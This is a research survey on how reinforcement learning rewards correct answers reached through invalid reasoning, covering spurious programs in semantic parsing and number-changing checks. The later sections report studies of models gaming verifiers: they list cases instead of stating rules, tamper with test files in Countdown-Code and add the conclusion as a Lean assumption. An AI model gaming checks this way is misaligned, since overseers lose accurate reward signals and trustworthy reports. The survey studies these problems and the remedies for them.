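The human labels from Mang and colleagues allow a comparison across benchmarks, with both of their trained models combined:

| Benchmark | Right answers judged | Invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |

Ren and colleagues found a similar rise. In mathematics, their panel flagged 0.5% of solutions on easy problems, 38.3% on contest problems and 41.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. Ding and colleagues likewise found that right answers most often rested on flawed reasoning when a model rarely solved the problem, as the formula for the invalid share predicts.

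The effect of answer format is less clear. Ren and colleagues found that their panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for and check than formulas, but don't claim to have shown that this caused the difference. Adding options to multiple-choice questions also made undeserved rewards rarer in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

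But OlympiadBench has the highest rate in the table, even though many of its answers are expressions, tuples or functions that would be very hard to guess. Its problems often require a proof that no other answers exist, and a model can skip that proof and still give the right answer. Neither making answers harder to guess nor running a program helps with this.

### A paired audit of prose and programs

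None of these audits judged prose and program traces by the same standard. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) comes closest. It tested seven models with and without a code interpreter on the same competition problems, chosen so that code would be useful but not enough. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. When GPT-5 compared the reasoning behind right answers, it preferred the version without the interpreter 52.4% of the time on average, though not for o4-mini or Claude Opus 4. Models with an interpreter tended to check cases numerically instead of proving the general claim.

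These solutions were still prose with some code in them. The model wrote the final answer itself, so the answer didn't have to follow from a program. A preference between two solutions also doesn't show how often either kind is invalid.

A proper comparison would have one model write several solutions to each problem in both prose and code, with only the interpreter supplying the programs' answers. Judges would then assess the reasoning in the solutions that earned full reward. The rate of flawed reasoning across all these solutions would show what training reinforces. The model may solve different problems in each format, so the audit should also report the rate on problems it solved in both.

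Judges can see whether a trace is code or prose. But the auditors can hide which model wrote it, remove the final answer, and mix in traces that reached wrong answers, so that judges can't assume the reasoning worked. Translating programs into prose would hide the format, but the translator might fix or introduce mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) offers a useful grading scale. Two models independently rated 239 AIME solutions with correct answers as rigorous, mostly sound, wrong at a step the answer depends on, or unclear, and they agreed on 228. The solutions sampled from different training methods were for different problems, which a paired audit would avoid. Agreement between two models doesn't show that they are right, so people should check at least a good part of the sample.

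The hardest part of the audit is defining invalid reasoning fairly. A program usually applies a formula without justifying it, and a strict judge might call the same step an unproved assumption if it appeared in prose. Prose also contains remarks like the one about two days in a day, which would never appear in code. The audit could therefore grade separately whether the steps compute what the question asks for and whether the solution justifies them. The first grade is closer to what the ReFT footnote is about.

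Such an audit would be affordable. If 12% of rewarded prose solutions and 6% of rewarded programs were invalid, about 350 solutions in each format would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the $27.50 an hour that Mang and colleagues paid their annotators, and ten minutes per solution, having two people read all 700 would cost about $6,400. The audit would be worth doing both before and after reinforcement learning, because a policy may learn new ways to reach correct answers through invalid reasoning during training.

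## Programs that return the right answer for the wrong reason

Semantic parsing, an older field, has a long record of programs earning undeserved rewards, though nobody has yet audited programs and prose side by side. A semantic parser translates a question into a small program, which a computer runs on a table, a database or a description of a scene. Early parsers learned from programs that experts had written by hand. Researchers later trained parsers on questions and answers alone, because non-experts can supply answers much more cheaply. The parser proposed programs, an interpreter ran them, and training reinforced those that returned the right answer.

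An interpreter produced every answer in these experiments, as in the ReFT program runs. Wrong programs still often earned rewards. Researchers call these programs spurious because they return the right answer for the given input but don't express what the question asks.

Suppose the question is how many eggs there are in 2 rows of 2. At least four short programs return 4:

| Program | 2 rows of 2 | 3 rows of 2 | 3 rows of 5 |
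|---|---|---|---|
| `rows * per_row` | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| `rows + per_row` | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| `per_row ** rows` | 4 | 8 | 125 |
| `rows + rows` | 4 | 6 | 6 |

With a third row, adding the two numbers gives the wrong answer, because 3 + 2 is 5 and there are now 6 eggs. But `rows + rows` still gives the right answer, because each row still has 2 eggs. If both numbers change, only multiplication gives the right answer.

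On real questions, far more programs return the right answer by coincidence. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) use the question of where an athlete last finished first. The answer is Thailand, but a program that looks up the venue of the longest recorded time also returns Thailand. For an average question about a Wikipedia table, their search found about 25,000 programs that returned the right answer. On a smaller set of questions for which they had written the correct program by hand, about 3,000 programs per question were equivalent to it.

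Arithmetic has the same problem. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) notes that many equations can produce a numeric answer on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, but typically only one is correct. *ComSearch* (2022) calls such coincidences "false-matching" and considers them the main obstacle for word-problem solvers that learn from answers. Some training methods even create them. When a solver's expression gave a wrong answer, *Learning by Fixing* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2020) searched for a small change that would give the right one and trained the solver on the result. If the solver had written 2 − 2 for the eggs, either 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 would count as a fix.

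### How training settles on a spurious program

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, worked out why learning from answers favours spurious programs. They used SCONE, a dataset in which each example has a starting scene, five instructions and the scene that results from each. In one of its three domains, the scene is a row of people with colored shirts and hats, and an instruction might send a man with a yellow hat to the spot just left of a woman dressed in blue. The correct program finds both people by their clothes:

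```
move(hasHat(yellow), leftOf(hasShirt(blue)))
```

A spurious one moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1, which happens to produce the same scene:

```
move(hasShirt(red), 1)
```

On average, at least 1,600 programs produced the right scene for each example, and almost all were spurious. Guu and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in a general-purpose language such as Python.

The problem starts during exploration, because training can only reinforce programs that the parser tries. An untrained parser picks each symbol more or less at random, which favours short programs. The spurious program above has four symbols and the correct one has six. With ten equally likely symbols at every step, the parser would write the spurious program 100 times as often. It would therefore probably find that program first and reinforce it, which would make it even less likely to try the correct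 one.

Finding the correct program doesn't solve the problem either. Guu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with maximum marginal likelihood, the field's other standard method, which maximizes the total probability of all programs that return the right answer. Both update the parser in a direction of the form

$$\sum_z q(z)\,R(z)\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x)$$

Here x is the instruction and z a program. R(z) is 1 if the program returns the right answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient is the direction that makes the program more probable, and q(z) sets how hard the update pushes. The two methods differ only in q:

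$$q_{\text{RL}}(z) = p(z \mid x) \qquad q_{\text{MML}}(z) = \frac{R(z)\,p(z \mid x)}{\sum_{z'} R(z')\,p(z' \mid x)}$$

Suppose the spurious program has a probability of 0.01 and the correct one 0.0001, and no other program returns the right answer. Reinforcement learning uses these probabilities as the programs' weights. Marginal likelihood rescales them to sum to 1, giving 0.99 and 0.01, so that an example counts fully even if the parser rarely solves it. With either method, the spurious program gets 99% of the weight because the parser already assigned it a higher probability.

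GRPO has the same bias towards programs that the policy already prefers. Like marginal likelihood, it gives extra weight to problems that the policy rarely solves, but two programs that solve the same problem get the same advantage, so the one that the policy writes 100 times as often is reinforced 100 times as often. Language models have a better starting point than these parsers, which began with random parameters. After SFT on worked programs, a policy should already prefer a correct program on many problems, and the bias then favours valid reasoning.

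### Randomized search and more equal updates

Guu and colleagues changed both steps. For exploration, they started from beam search, which builds programs one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial programs at each step. This makes the parser try different programs, whereas sampling can draw the same probable program repeatedly. They then filled some of the places with randomly chosen partial programs, which gives an unlikely but correct program a chance of being found.

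For the update, they raised the marginal-likelihood weights to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescaled them:

$$q_\beta(z) = \frac{q_{\text{MML}}(z)^\beta}{\sum_{z'} q_{\text{MML}}(z')^\beta}$$

At β = 1, the split between the two programs stays at 99:1. At β = 0.5, it becomes about 91:9, and at β = 0, every rewarded program gets the same weight.

Giving the rewarded programs equal weights can work even when almost all of them are spurious, because the parser learns from many examples at once. Whenever an instruction mentions a yellow hat, some correct program contains `hasHat(yellow)`, so the updates that favour it add up. The spurious programs for those instructions follow no common pattern, so their updates partly cancel. This defence would be weaker against a shortcut that works on many problems, such as picking the closest answer option, because the updates that favour the shortcut would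 also add up.

The full method, RANDOMER, clearly outperformed the standard methods in two of SCONE's three domains. The table gives the share of test examples in which the parser produced the right scene after all five instructions.

| Method | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.6% | 37.3% | 33.9% |
| Marginal likelihood with beam search | 47.3% | 32.2% | 32.5% |
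| RANDOMER | 52.9% | 37.1% | 46.2% |

RANDOMER's largest gain came in Scene, where a program can identify the same person by shirt, hat or position. It did no better than reinforcement learning in Tangrams, where programs can refer to objects only by position, so a wrong program is less likely to return the right answer by coincidence.

In Scene, randomizing a beam of 32 programs raised accuracy from 20.1% to 33.5%, while enlarging the beam to 128 without randomization lowered it from 20.1% to 13.9%. Weighting programs equally then raised accuracy in Scene from 33.5% to 42.4%, but lowered it in Tangrams from 34.3% to 23.5%, and no value of β was best everywhere.

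On one training example, the parser trained with ordinary beam search had a higher expected reward than RANDOMER despite favoring a spurious program. It put 88.7% of its probability on that program, which identified a person by position. RANDOMER's most probable program was correct but had a probability of only 12.2%. At test time, the first parser always referred to people by position rather than by what they wore.

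### One program, several inputs

A more direct remedy is to run each program on more than one input. Pasupat and Liang did this by shuffling the contents of a table's columns to make fictitious tables, which usually changes the correct answer to the question. They generated 30 tables per question and chose the five that would best distinguish the competing programs, since spurious programs can still return the right answer on some tables. With correct answers for those five, they could rule out 98.3% of the spurious programs.

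Getting the answers was harder. When crowd workers supplied them, the test wrongly ruled out every program for 11.3% of the questions and the correct programs for another 9%. Some workers made mistakes, some shuffled tables made no sense (a person could die before being born), and some questions were ambiguous on the new data. On the remaining questions, the test removed 92.1% of the spurious programs. When each program was allowed one mismatch, the test ruled out every program for only 3% of the questions, but it removed just 78% of the spurious ones.

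If errors in the five answers were independent, an error rate of about 4% per answer would be enough to lose the correct program on 20% of the questions.

Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, trained a parser on the NLVR dataset, which contains sentences such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall". The parser must write a program that decides whether the sentence is true of an image. A random program is right half the time because there are only two possible answers. Each sentence comes with four images, so Goldman and colleagues rewarded a program only if it was right about all four, which cut the chance of a random program being rewarded from 1/2 to 1/16.

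The effect on the rewards can be large. If one program in ten is correct, a lucky-answer rate of 1/2 makes 82% of the rewarded programs spurious. At 1/16, the share is 36%. (This treats the four results as independent coin flips. A program that is only slightly wrong, say one that checks for "at least 3" squares when the sentence says "exactly 3", will pass much more often.)

| Reward | Right about an image | Right about all four images |
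|---|---|---|
| Program must be right about one image | 58.2% | 11.2% |
| Program must be right about all four | 85.7% | 67.4% |

When Goldman and colleagues rewarded a parser one image at a time, it learned very little, because always answering "true" would have scored 55.3% on single images. They changed only the reward in this comparison, so it is some of the best evidence that spurious programs can ruin training even when an interpreter runs every program.

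Besides the stricter reward, the parser needed a warm-up on automatically generated programs and a memory of program patterns that had worked on similar sentences. Without either, it scored 53.2% on single images. A reward that requires four right answers is harder to earn by luck, but a parser early in training also earns it less often, which leaves it little to learn from.

### Comparing programs with each other

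Other remedies do not require new answers. *Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (Misra, Chang and colleagues, 2018) steered the search towards programs whose words match the question, for instance by linking "most" to the keyword `Max`. Together with a new update rule, this scored 5.0 points higher than earlier work on a set of questions about tables.

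Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, compared programs across related sentences. If two NLVR sentences both mention "a yellow object above a black object", their programs should share the part that translates that phrase. The researchers made 1,579 pairs of such sentences and gave a program extra reward if it translated the shared phrase the same way as programs for the paired sentence did.

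This only works if the programming language lets a phrase be translated the same way everywhere, so they first redesigned the language. On the public test set, the redesign raised the share of sentences with correct answers for all four images from 61.3% to 69.6%, and the extra reward raised it to 71.0%, so most of the improvement came from the redesign. On a separate hidden test set, the two changes together raised the share from 64.3% to 74.0%.

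Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, took all the programs that matched the known answer for a sentence and ran them on about 80 other images, without knowing the right answers for those images. They then took a majority vote on each image and discarded programs that agreed with the majority on fewer than 80% of the images. The method relies on correct programs agreeing with one another while spurious ones are wrong in different ways.

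The filter raised the share of NLVR test sentences that the parser got right on all four images by 1.2 points. On questions about Wikipedia tables, it raised test accuracy only from 44.5% to 44.8%. In 30 examples Lee and colleagues labelled by hand, nearly every program the filter discarded was spurious, but it caught only 40% of the spurious programs. A stricter threshold caught 82% but produced a worse parser, perhaps because it also discarded good programs early in training.

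A vote also fails when most programs share a mistake. For the sentence "There are 2 black blocks", most programs checked for at least 2 rather than exactly 2, and a program that only checked whether any box contained an object got a perfect score.

### Changing the numbers in mathematics problems

A single run can't show whether a program's calculation fits the problem, but running it again with different numbers is a useful test that takes little compute. In the babysitting problem, the spurious program `60 - minutes` returns the correct 10 dollars for 50 minutes of work. For 40 minutes it returns 20, while the right answer is 8. A hard-coded `return 10` also fails on the new numbers. The test can therefore catch both spurious formulas and hard-coded answers, two of the ways a program can earn an undeserved reward on a single run.

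A computer can't rerun a prose solution with new numbers. The model has to write a new solution, and it may reason differently the second time. The result gives some evidence of the model's general ability, but it doesn't test the first trace, which earned the reward.

The test requires the program to take the quantities in the question as inputs, which is easy if it begins with lines like `minutes = 50` and harder if the model has already turned 50/60 into 5/6. The new numbers must make sense together. For example, a problem can't require choosing 20 items from a set of 10. The numbers must also cover every part of the question, because a program that ignores overtime pay will pass if no version includes overtime. Someone must also supply a reference answer for each changed problem.

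Reference answers can come from another program. *ReasonAgain* (2024) built a benchmark by having GPT-4o write a program for each problem, keeping the programs that returned the known answer, and rerunning them with new values. The filter left 1,121 of 2,000 problems from GSM8K but only 268 of 1,000 from the harder MATH dataset. A spurious program that returns the known answer also passes this filter, and it would then supply wrong reference answers for the new values.

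*Executable Functional Abstractions* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) shows the same limit. It describes training a model to write programs that generate new versions of competition problems and solve them. Automatic tests checked, among other things, that the numbers really varied, that the same numbers always gave the same answer, and that the original numbers gave the original answer. Over several rounds of training, the share of programs that passed on the hardest problems rose from 66% to 79%. But a program that solves the egg problem by adding would also pass, because no test has an independent answer for 3 rows.

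In *AdaR*, Lai, Geng and colleagues (2025) come closest to using changed numbers in mathematical reinforcement learning. They had a large model turn the worked solution to each of 9,000 word problems into a program. They then changed the numbers in each problem at random, to as much as six times their original size, and ran the program to get the new answer. To catch bad reference answers, they checked that the program reproduced the original answer and that a mathematical language model, given the changed problem and the program as a guide, agreed with the new answer. They dropped a problem if 50 attempts produced no valid version.

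The policy wrote its solutions in prose, so the programs only produced the reference answers. Each trace's reward still depended on a single answer, so a trace that reached the right answer by luck received the full reward. But a habit that works only for particular numbers should fail on most others, so training should discourage it on average.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 66.6% across nine test sets after this training, compared with 56.9% after ordinary RLVR on the same number of problems. DeepSeekMath-7B and LLaMA3-8B gained less, at 2.1 and 3.4 points respectively. In a separate comparison, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen on four versions of each of 2,250 problems. It scored 49.9% on harder, unfamiliar test sets, compared with 37.2% after training on 9,000 different problems, so varying the numbers helped more than using a wider range of questions.

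The Qwen models were also tested on two component skills: writing a correct program for a problem, and working out a given program's output without an interpreter.

| Training | Right answers in prose | Correct programs written | Outputs worked out correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.1% | 75.2% | 54.9% |
| SFT, then ordinary RLVR | 81.8% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| SFT, then RLVR with changed numbers | 86.1% | 81.0% | 90.8% |

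Ordinary RLVR made the model better at reaching answers but worse at writing programs for the same kind of problem. This would be expected if some of its rewards had gone to bad reasoning, though a loss of coding practice could also have contributed. RLVR with changed numbers also trained only on prose, yet it improved the programs. When Lai and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on its own correct prose solutions to the changed problems, only 72.4% of its programs were correct. The biggest change, however, was in calculation, and practice with larger numbers could explain much of the overall gain. Lai and colleagues didn't count how many rewarded traces contained invalid reasoning, so the effect on undeserved rewards is an inference.

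Other projects use changed inputs only to evaluate models. *VAR-MATH* (2025) changes the inputs of competition problems, and *UTMath* (2024) requires a general program that passes all of more than 68 test cases per problem. None of these projects trained a policy with the reward that Goldman and colleagues used. In mathematics, that reward would go only to a program that solves several versions of its problem. The reference answers would need to be produced only once, since they could be reused for every attempt, and rerunning a short program takes almost no compute.

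## Training runs in which the reasoning moved outside the program

Hard-coded programs can become the norm during training when a model is allowed to reason in prose before it writes its program. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Poech (2025) give the clearest example in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer GSM8K problems with programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. Their most accurate model solved 89.87% of the problems, but only 1.60% of its programs passed a basic check for structure. The model did most of its reasoning in prose and used Prolog only for the last step.

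### Prolog programs that only state the answer

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, from which an interpreter works out the answer. In the reference solutions for GSM8K, the facts hold the numbers from the problem and a final clause called `solve` does the calculation. If Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, the program looks roughly like this:

```prolog
clips(april, 48).
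solve(Total) :-
    clips(april, April),
    { May = April / 2 },
    { Total = April + May }.
```

In another problem, Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. She bakes half of the rest today and a third of what then remains tomorrow. The trained model worked through this correctly in seven prose steps, got 10 cakes still to bake, and wrote this program:

```prolog
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

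The reward for this answer was deserved, since the prose reasoning was sound. But the model had produced the number itself, as in a prose trace, so running the program checked nothing. The model could equally have worked out 9 in prose and submitted a program that returns 10.

The simplest set of rewards in the study gave 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a wrong number, and 0.5 for a program that failed to produce a number, with further points for format and Prolog syntax. This made programs that only state a number a safe choice. They almost always run, so they earn at least 1 point even when the number is wrong, while a program that does the whole calculation has more ways to fail.

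### What rewarding structure changed

Mellgren and colleagues tried four prompts. The minimal prompt included a template whose last line set the result to the "final numeric answer", which is close to an instruction to hard-code the answer. The structured prompt called for numbered steps in prose, then code with any constants it needed. The self-review prompt added an instruction to check the prose before writing code. The declarative prompt required the model to turn every number in the problem into a named fact and look those facts up in the final clause.

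They combined each prompt with three sets of rewards. The simplest rewarded the answer, the format and the syntax. The second added a reward for resembling the reference program. The third also rewarded helper facts and arithmetic constraints, but cut the reward for this structure by 80% if the final clause just stated a number.

The models were tested on 375 problems in two main ways. Single-try testing runs one program per problem. Multiple-try testing draws up to 20 solutions and stops at the first whose program returns a number, even if the number is wrong. Retrying therefore makes up for crashes and missing code but not for wrong answers. A program counts as structured if it has at least one helper predicate (a named fact or rule besides `solve`) and at least one arithmetic constraint.

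| Prompt | Structure rewarded? | Single-try, accuracy / structured | Multiple-try, accuracy / structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | no | 77.87% / 0.00% | 85.33% / 0.27% |
| | yes | 82.67% / 0.27% | 82.93% / 0.00% |
| Structured | no | 85.33% / 1.07% | 89.87% / 1.60% |
| | yes | 64.27% / 66.93% | 83.73% / 89.60% |
| Self-review | no | 74.40% / 0.80% | 88.53% / 1.33% |
| | yes | 72.00% / 76.27% | 87.73% / 91.47% |
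| Declarative | no | 34.40% / 49.60% | 66.93% / 94.67% |
| | yes | 26.27% / 42.40% | 62.40% / 90.40% |

With the structured prompt, training with the fullest set of rewards moved much more of the work into the code. With multiple tries, the share of structured programs rose from 1.60% to 89.60%, while accuracy fell by about 6 points. With a single try, accuracy fell by 21 points. Most of the 21-point loss must have come from programs that returned no number, because retrying recovered it. But each program runs only once during training, so rewarding answers alone favors programs that do less.

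Rewarding resemblance to the reference program had little effect on structure. With the structured prompt, it raised the share of structured programs only to 3.20%.

Mellgren and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and auditability, and suggest that developers choose between them according to the application. The trade-off looks much less fixed with the self-review prompt, where the structure rewards raised the share of structured programs from 1.33% to 91.47% with multiple-try and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, or three problems out of 375. Each figure seems to come from one training run, so small differences between prompts could be due to chance.

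The structure rewards also reduced the weight on correct answers. Correctness made up 15% of the fullest reward at the start of training and 45% at the end, compared with about 44% of the available points throughout training in the simplest set. This change, rather than the difficulty of writing fuller programs, may explain some of the lost accuracy.

The prompt mattered as much as the rewards. With the minimal prompt, almost no programs were structured even when structure earned points, probably because the policy rarely wrote a helper predicate that training could reinforce. With the declarative prompt, 94.67% of programs were structured even without a reward for structure. But such programs were hard for the 3-billion-parameter model to write, and about a third of its answers were wrong even with retries.

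A program can count as unstructured without being hard-coded. In one of the paper's examples, Michael has 36 pets, of which 25% are dogs, 50% are cats and the rest are bunnies. The model wrote a single constraint, `X = 36 - (0.25 * 36 + 0.50 * 36)`. All of the arithmetic is in the code, but the program counts as unstructured because it has no helper predicate. A program that returns a number worked out in prose could also count as structured if it stated an unused fact. So the 1.60% doesn't mean that the other 98.4% were hard-coded, and the paper doesn't report how many were.

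When Mellgren and colleagues tested a model on multiple-choice questions from two general exam benchmarks, hard-coding was unavoidable because the prompt asked for a program that sets the result to the number of the chosen option. Prolog then only repeats the model's choice, even if it was a guess. The MathQA programs in the ReFT experiments, by contrast, had to compute a value and find it among the options.

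The ReFT set-up also made hard-coding less likely because its program traces had no separate section for prose, and its SFT warm-up and KL penalty kept the models closer to worked programs. Mellgren and colleagues applied GRPO directly to an instruction-tuned model, and 1.07% of its programs were structured with a single try. When they instead fine-tuned the same model on the reference programs, the figure was 64.27%, although the model solved only 21.60% of the problems. In the ReFT paper, raters gave high scores to the logic of 50 correct GSM8K programs, which also suggests that hard-coding was rare there.

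### Logical rules that only list the cases

Programs can also pass a check by storing the expected results instead of finding the general rule the task asks for. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must state a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A checker runs the rule on the same trains and compares the results with the labels.

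Some models passed by listing the eastbound trains individually. Others wrote what looked like a rule but named particular cars, which amounts to the same list. The models were prompted for a rule that captures the pattern, but the checker only tested whether the labels were correct.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colors and other properties, and ran the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. This is a version of running one program on several inputs, and it needs no new answers because each train keeps its label. In arithmetic, renaming Louise wouldn't expose the program that returns 10, so the numbers have to change. Renaming also fails to detect a rule based on an irrelevant property that happens to separate the trains correctly.

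The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles across four difficulty levels. The figures below come from the group's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which covers many more models than the paper.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Puzzles passed only by listing cases | Puzzles solved with a general rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (medium) | 368 | 47% |
| o3-mini | 140 | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 mini (high) | 83 | 79.5% |
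| GPT-5 | 4 | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 32.2% |

Most of the lists were answers to hard puzzles. At the highest difficulty level, GPT-5 nano passed 184 of 250 puzzles with a list and solved about 3% with a general rule. Roughly 96% of its passing answers at that level were therefore lists, and almost all the reward from the simple check would have been undeserved. As with lucky answers in mathematics, the share of bad passes was highest where the model rarely solved the problem.

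Helff and colleagues found lists only from models they believed had RLVR training, and they conclude that such training can cause the behavior. It often doesn't, since most of the reasoning models on the leaderboard have counts at or near zero, and every count above 13 comes from one of four OpenAI models. The paper also reports that more reasoning effort led to more lists, as GPT-5 mini went from 0 at low effort to 83 at high effort. But the count for the open model GPT-OSS 120B rose from 4 at low effort to 57 at medium, then fell to 11 at high.

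Helff and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by training two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, with the same method and puzzles. They rewarded one copy for passing the simple check and the other for passing after the renaming. In the first copy, the two measures of success rose together until about step 250. The reward for passing the simple check then kept rising while success after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

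Both copies had to write rules in a formal language, and a computer ran all the rules. Only the check differed. Execution alone didn't keep the rewards accurate, but running the rules a second time on renamed trains did.

### How the behavior starts and spreads

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment to study where such behavior comes from. The model is given numbers and must combine them arithmetically to reach a target. It submits code and earns the reward if it passes a test. The model can also alter the files that define the problem and the test, so it can pass without solving the problem. A separate check, which does not affect the reward, records whether the arithmetic was right.

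They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight instruction-tuned models. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test, while the other six improved at the task itself.

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the six resistant models SFT before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by gaming it. That was enough to change the outcome for several models. Qwen2.5-7B ended up gaming the test in 96.3% of its responses, and Qwen3-8B also reached a very high rate, but Llama-3.1-8B never learned to game it. The models hardly gamed the test at the start of reinforcement learning, so a check right after SFT could easily have missed the problem.

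With the SFT set fixed at 2,000 solutions, raising the share of bad examples from 5% to 10% or 20% made three smaller models start gaming the test earlier. In two of them, gaming also leveled off at a higher rate.

The habit carried over to ordinary programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues showed models some test cases from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and hid others. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that merely reproduced expected outputs or used similar tricks rose from 3% before any training to 38% after SFT and reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. GPT-5 nano classified the solutions, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

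Other models may be less prone to this. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers used about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen3 models tend not to generalize it from one problem to another, whereas GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily after supervised fine-tuning.

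Removing the bad examples before SFT was the most effective remedy in Countdown-Code. Gaming then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems properly, the highest rate of any remedy. Reducing the reward when the model tampered with a file also worked, without hurting real performance. Telling the model not to tamper reduced gaming, but the model also solved fewer problems properly, and with the stricter wording it solved none.

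Developers who train on program traces could apply the same remedy. A hard-coded program would have passed the answer check that filtered most of the ReFT demonstrations. Programs that contain no calculation are easy to find, and the Countdown-Code results suggest that removing even a small number could matter.

If the aim is to have the reasoning in the program, answer-matching leaves a loophole, because a model can reason outside the program and still match the answer, as the Prolog models did. Khalifa and colleagues say that ordinary answer-matching in mathematics leaves no natural loophole, because matching the answer and solving the problem nearly coincide. That is reasonable if only a right answer is wanted, and their own measure of real success also depends only on the final expression, not on how the model found it.

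### Whether prose beside a program does any harm

Reasoning in prose beside a program may be harmless if only accuracy matters. The most accurate Prolog model reasoned in prose, and a developer who needs correct answers to word problems seems to have little reason to prefer a less accurate model. GSM8K answers are also numbers, which are harder to guess than option letters, so most correct answers probably come from sound reasoning in the prose.

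Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, offer some support for this view. They prompted three reasoning models, without training them, to write programs for scheduling, planning and logic problems. In 85% of 2,000 responses, the model had already done at least part of the program's computation in its reasoning, by trying out values or ruling them out. This usually had no effect on the program, which in most cases still computed the answer from scratch. On the same problem, responses with more of this reasoning were neither more nor less accurate.

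About 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of their answer from the prose. Most of these had only some decisions fixed in advance, and 47 were fully hard-coded, 40 of them by one model on one type of problem. The hard-coded programs did no damage when the prose was right, and all 26 that could be checked in that case passed. When the prose was wrong, the difference was clear:

| Program | Cases where the prose answer was wrong | Program still correct |
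|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | 19 | 0% |
| Computes the answer itself | 84 | 32% |

A program that does its own calculation can therefore correct a mistake in the prose, but in 37 of the 84 cases it returned the same wrong answer as the prose. The same misunderstanding of a problem can presumably affect both the prose and the program.

Prose beside a program is mostly harmless as long as the program still computes the answer. Hard-coding the answer can be harmless too, if the prose is reliable and nobody will reuse the program on other inputs. But this argument concerns only the accuracy of the model's answers, and its rewards can still be inaccurate. If the model reaches 10 through bad reasoning and submits a program that returns 10, it earns full reward, so hard-coding removes the protection for which a developer might have chosen programs.

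Even capable models don't always hard-code answers. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and then prove the conclusions. A model could cheat by adding the conclusion to its list of assumptions, much as a program can hard-code an answer with `return 10`. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, the researchers found no systematic cheating, even with prompts designed to encourage it. The models usually reported that they couldn't find a proof.

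Cheating became more common when the researchers fixed the translation before asking for the proof. GPT-5 added assumptions in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of those, the assumption was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 rarely did this, but it sometimes mistranslated the problem in ways that made the proof easier, which was harder to detect. Both models were free to report failure. In training with final-answer rewards, admitting failure gets no reward, so the restraint Kim and colleagues observed might not last.

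### Keeping the calculation in the program

The evidence narrows the argument for programs. An interpreter makes undeserved rewards rarer only if something keeps the reasoning in the code, and a reward for right answers doesn't do that. It may even work against code when the model can call an interpreter during its reasoning and then write the final answer itself. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyzes a version of GRPO for this setting, in which a response consists of several turns and all of its tokens share one advantage. For a group of responses to the same problem, the total credit that goes to code is

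$$C = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\,(m^{+} - m^{-})$$

Here M is the number of turns in the group, N is the number of tokens and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards over the turns. The average number of code tokens per turn is m⁺ in correct responses and m⁻ in incorrect ones. The total is negative if incorrect responses contain more code per turn, even when most responses are correct.

For example, suppose that four responses have two turns each. Three are correct and have 40 code tokens per turn, and one is incorrect and has 60 per turn. The advantages are about +0.58 for each correct response and −1.73 for the incorrect one. Before dividing by N, code receives 240 × 0.58 ≈ 139 in positive credit and 120 × 1.73 ≈ 208 in negative credit. Incorrect responses do tend to contain more code, partly because a model that gets an error message usually tries again.

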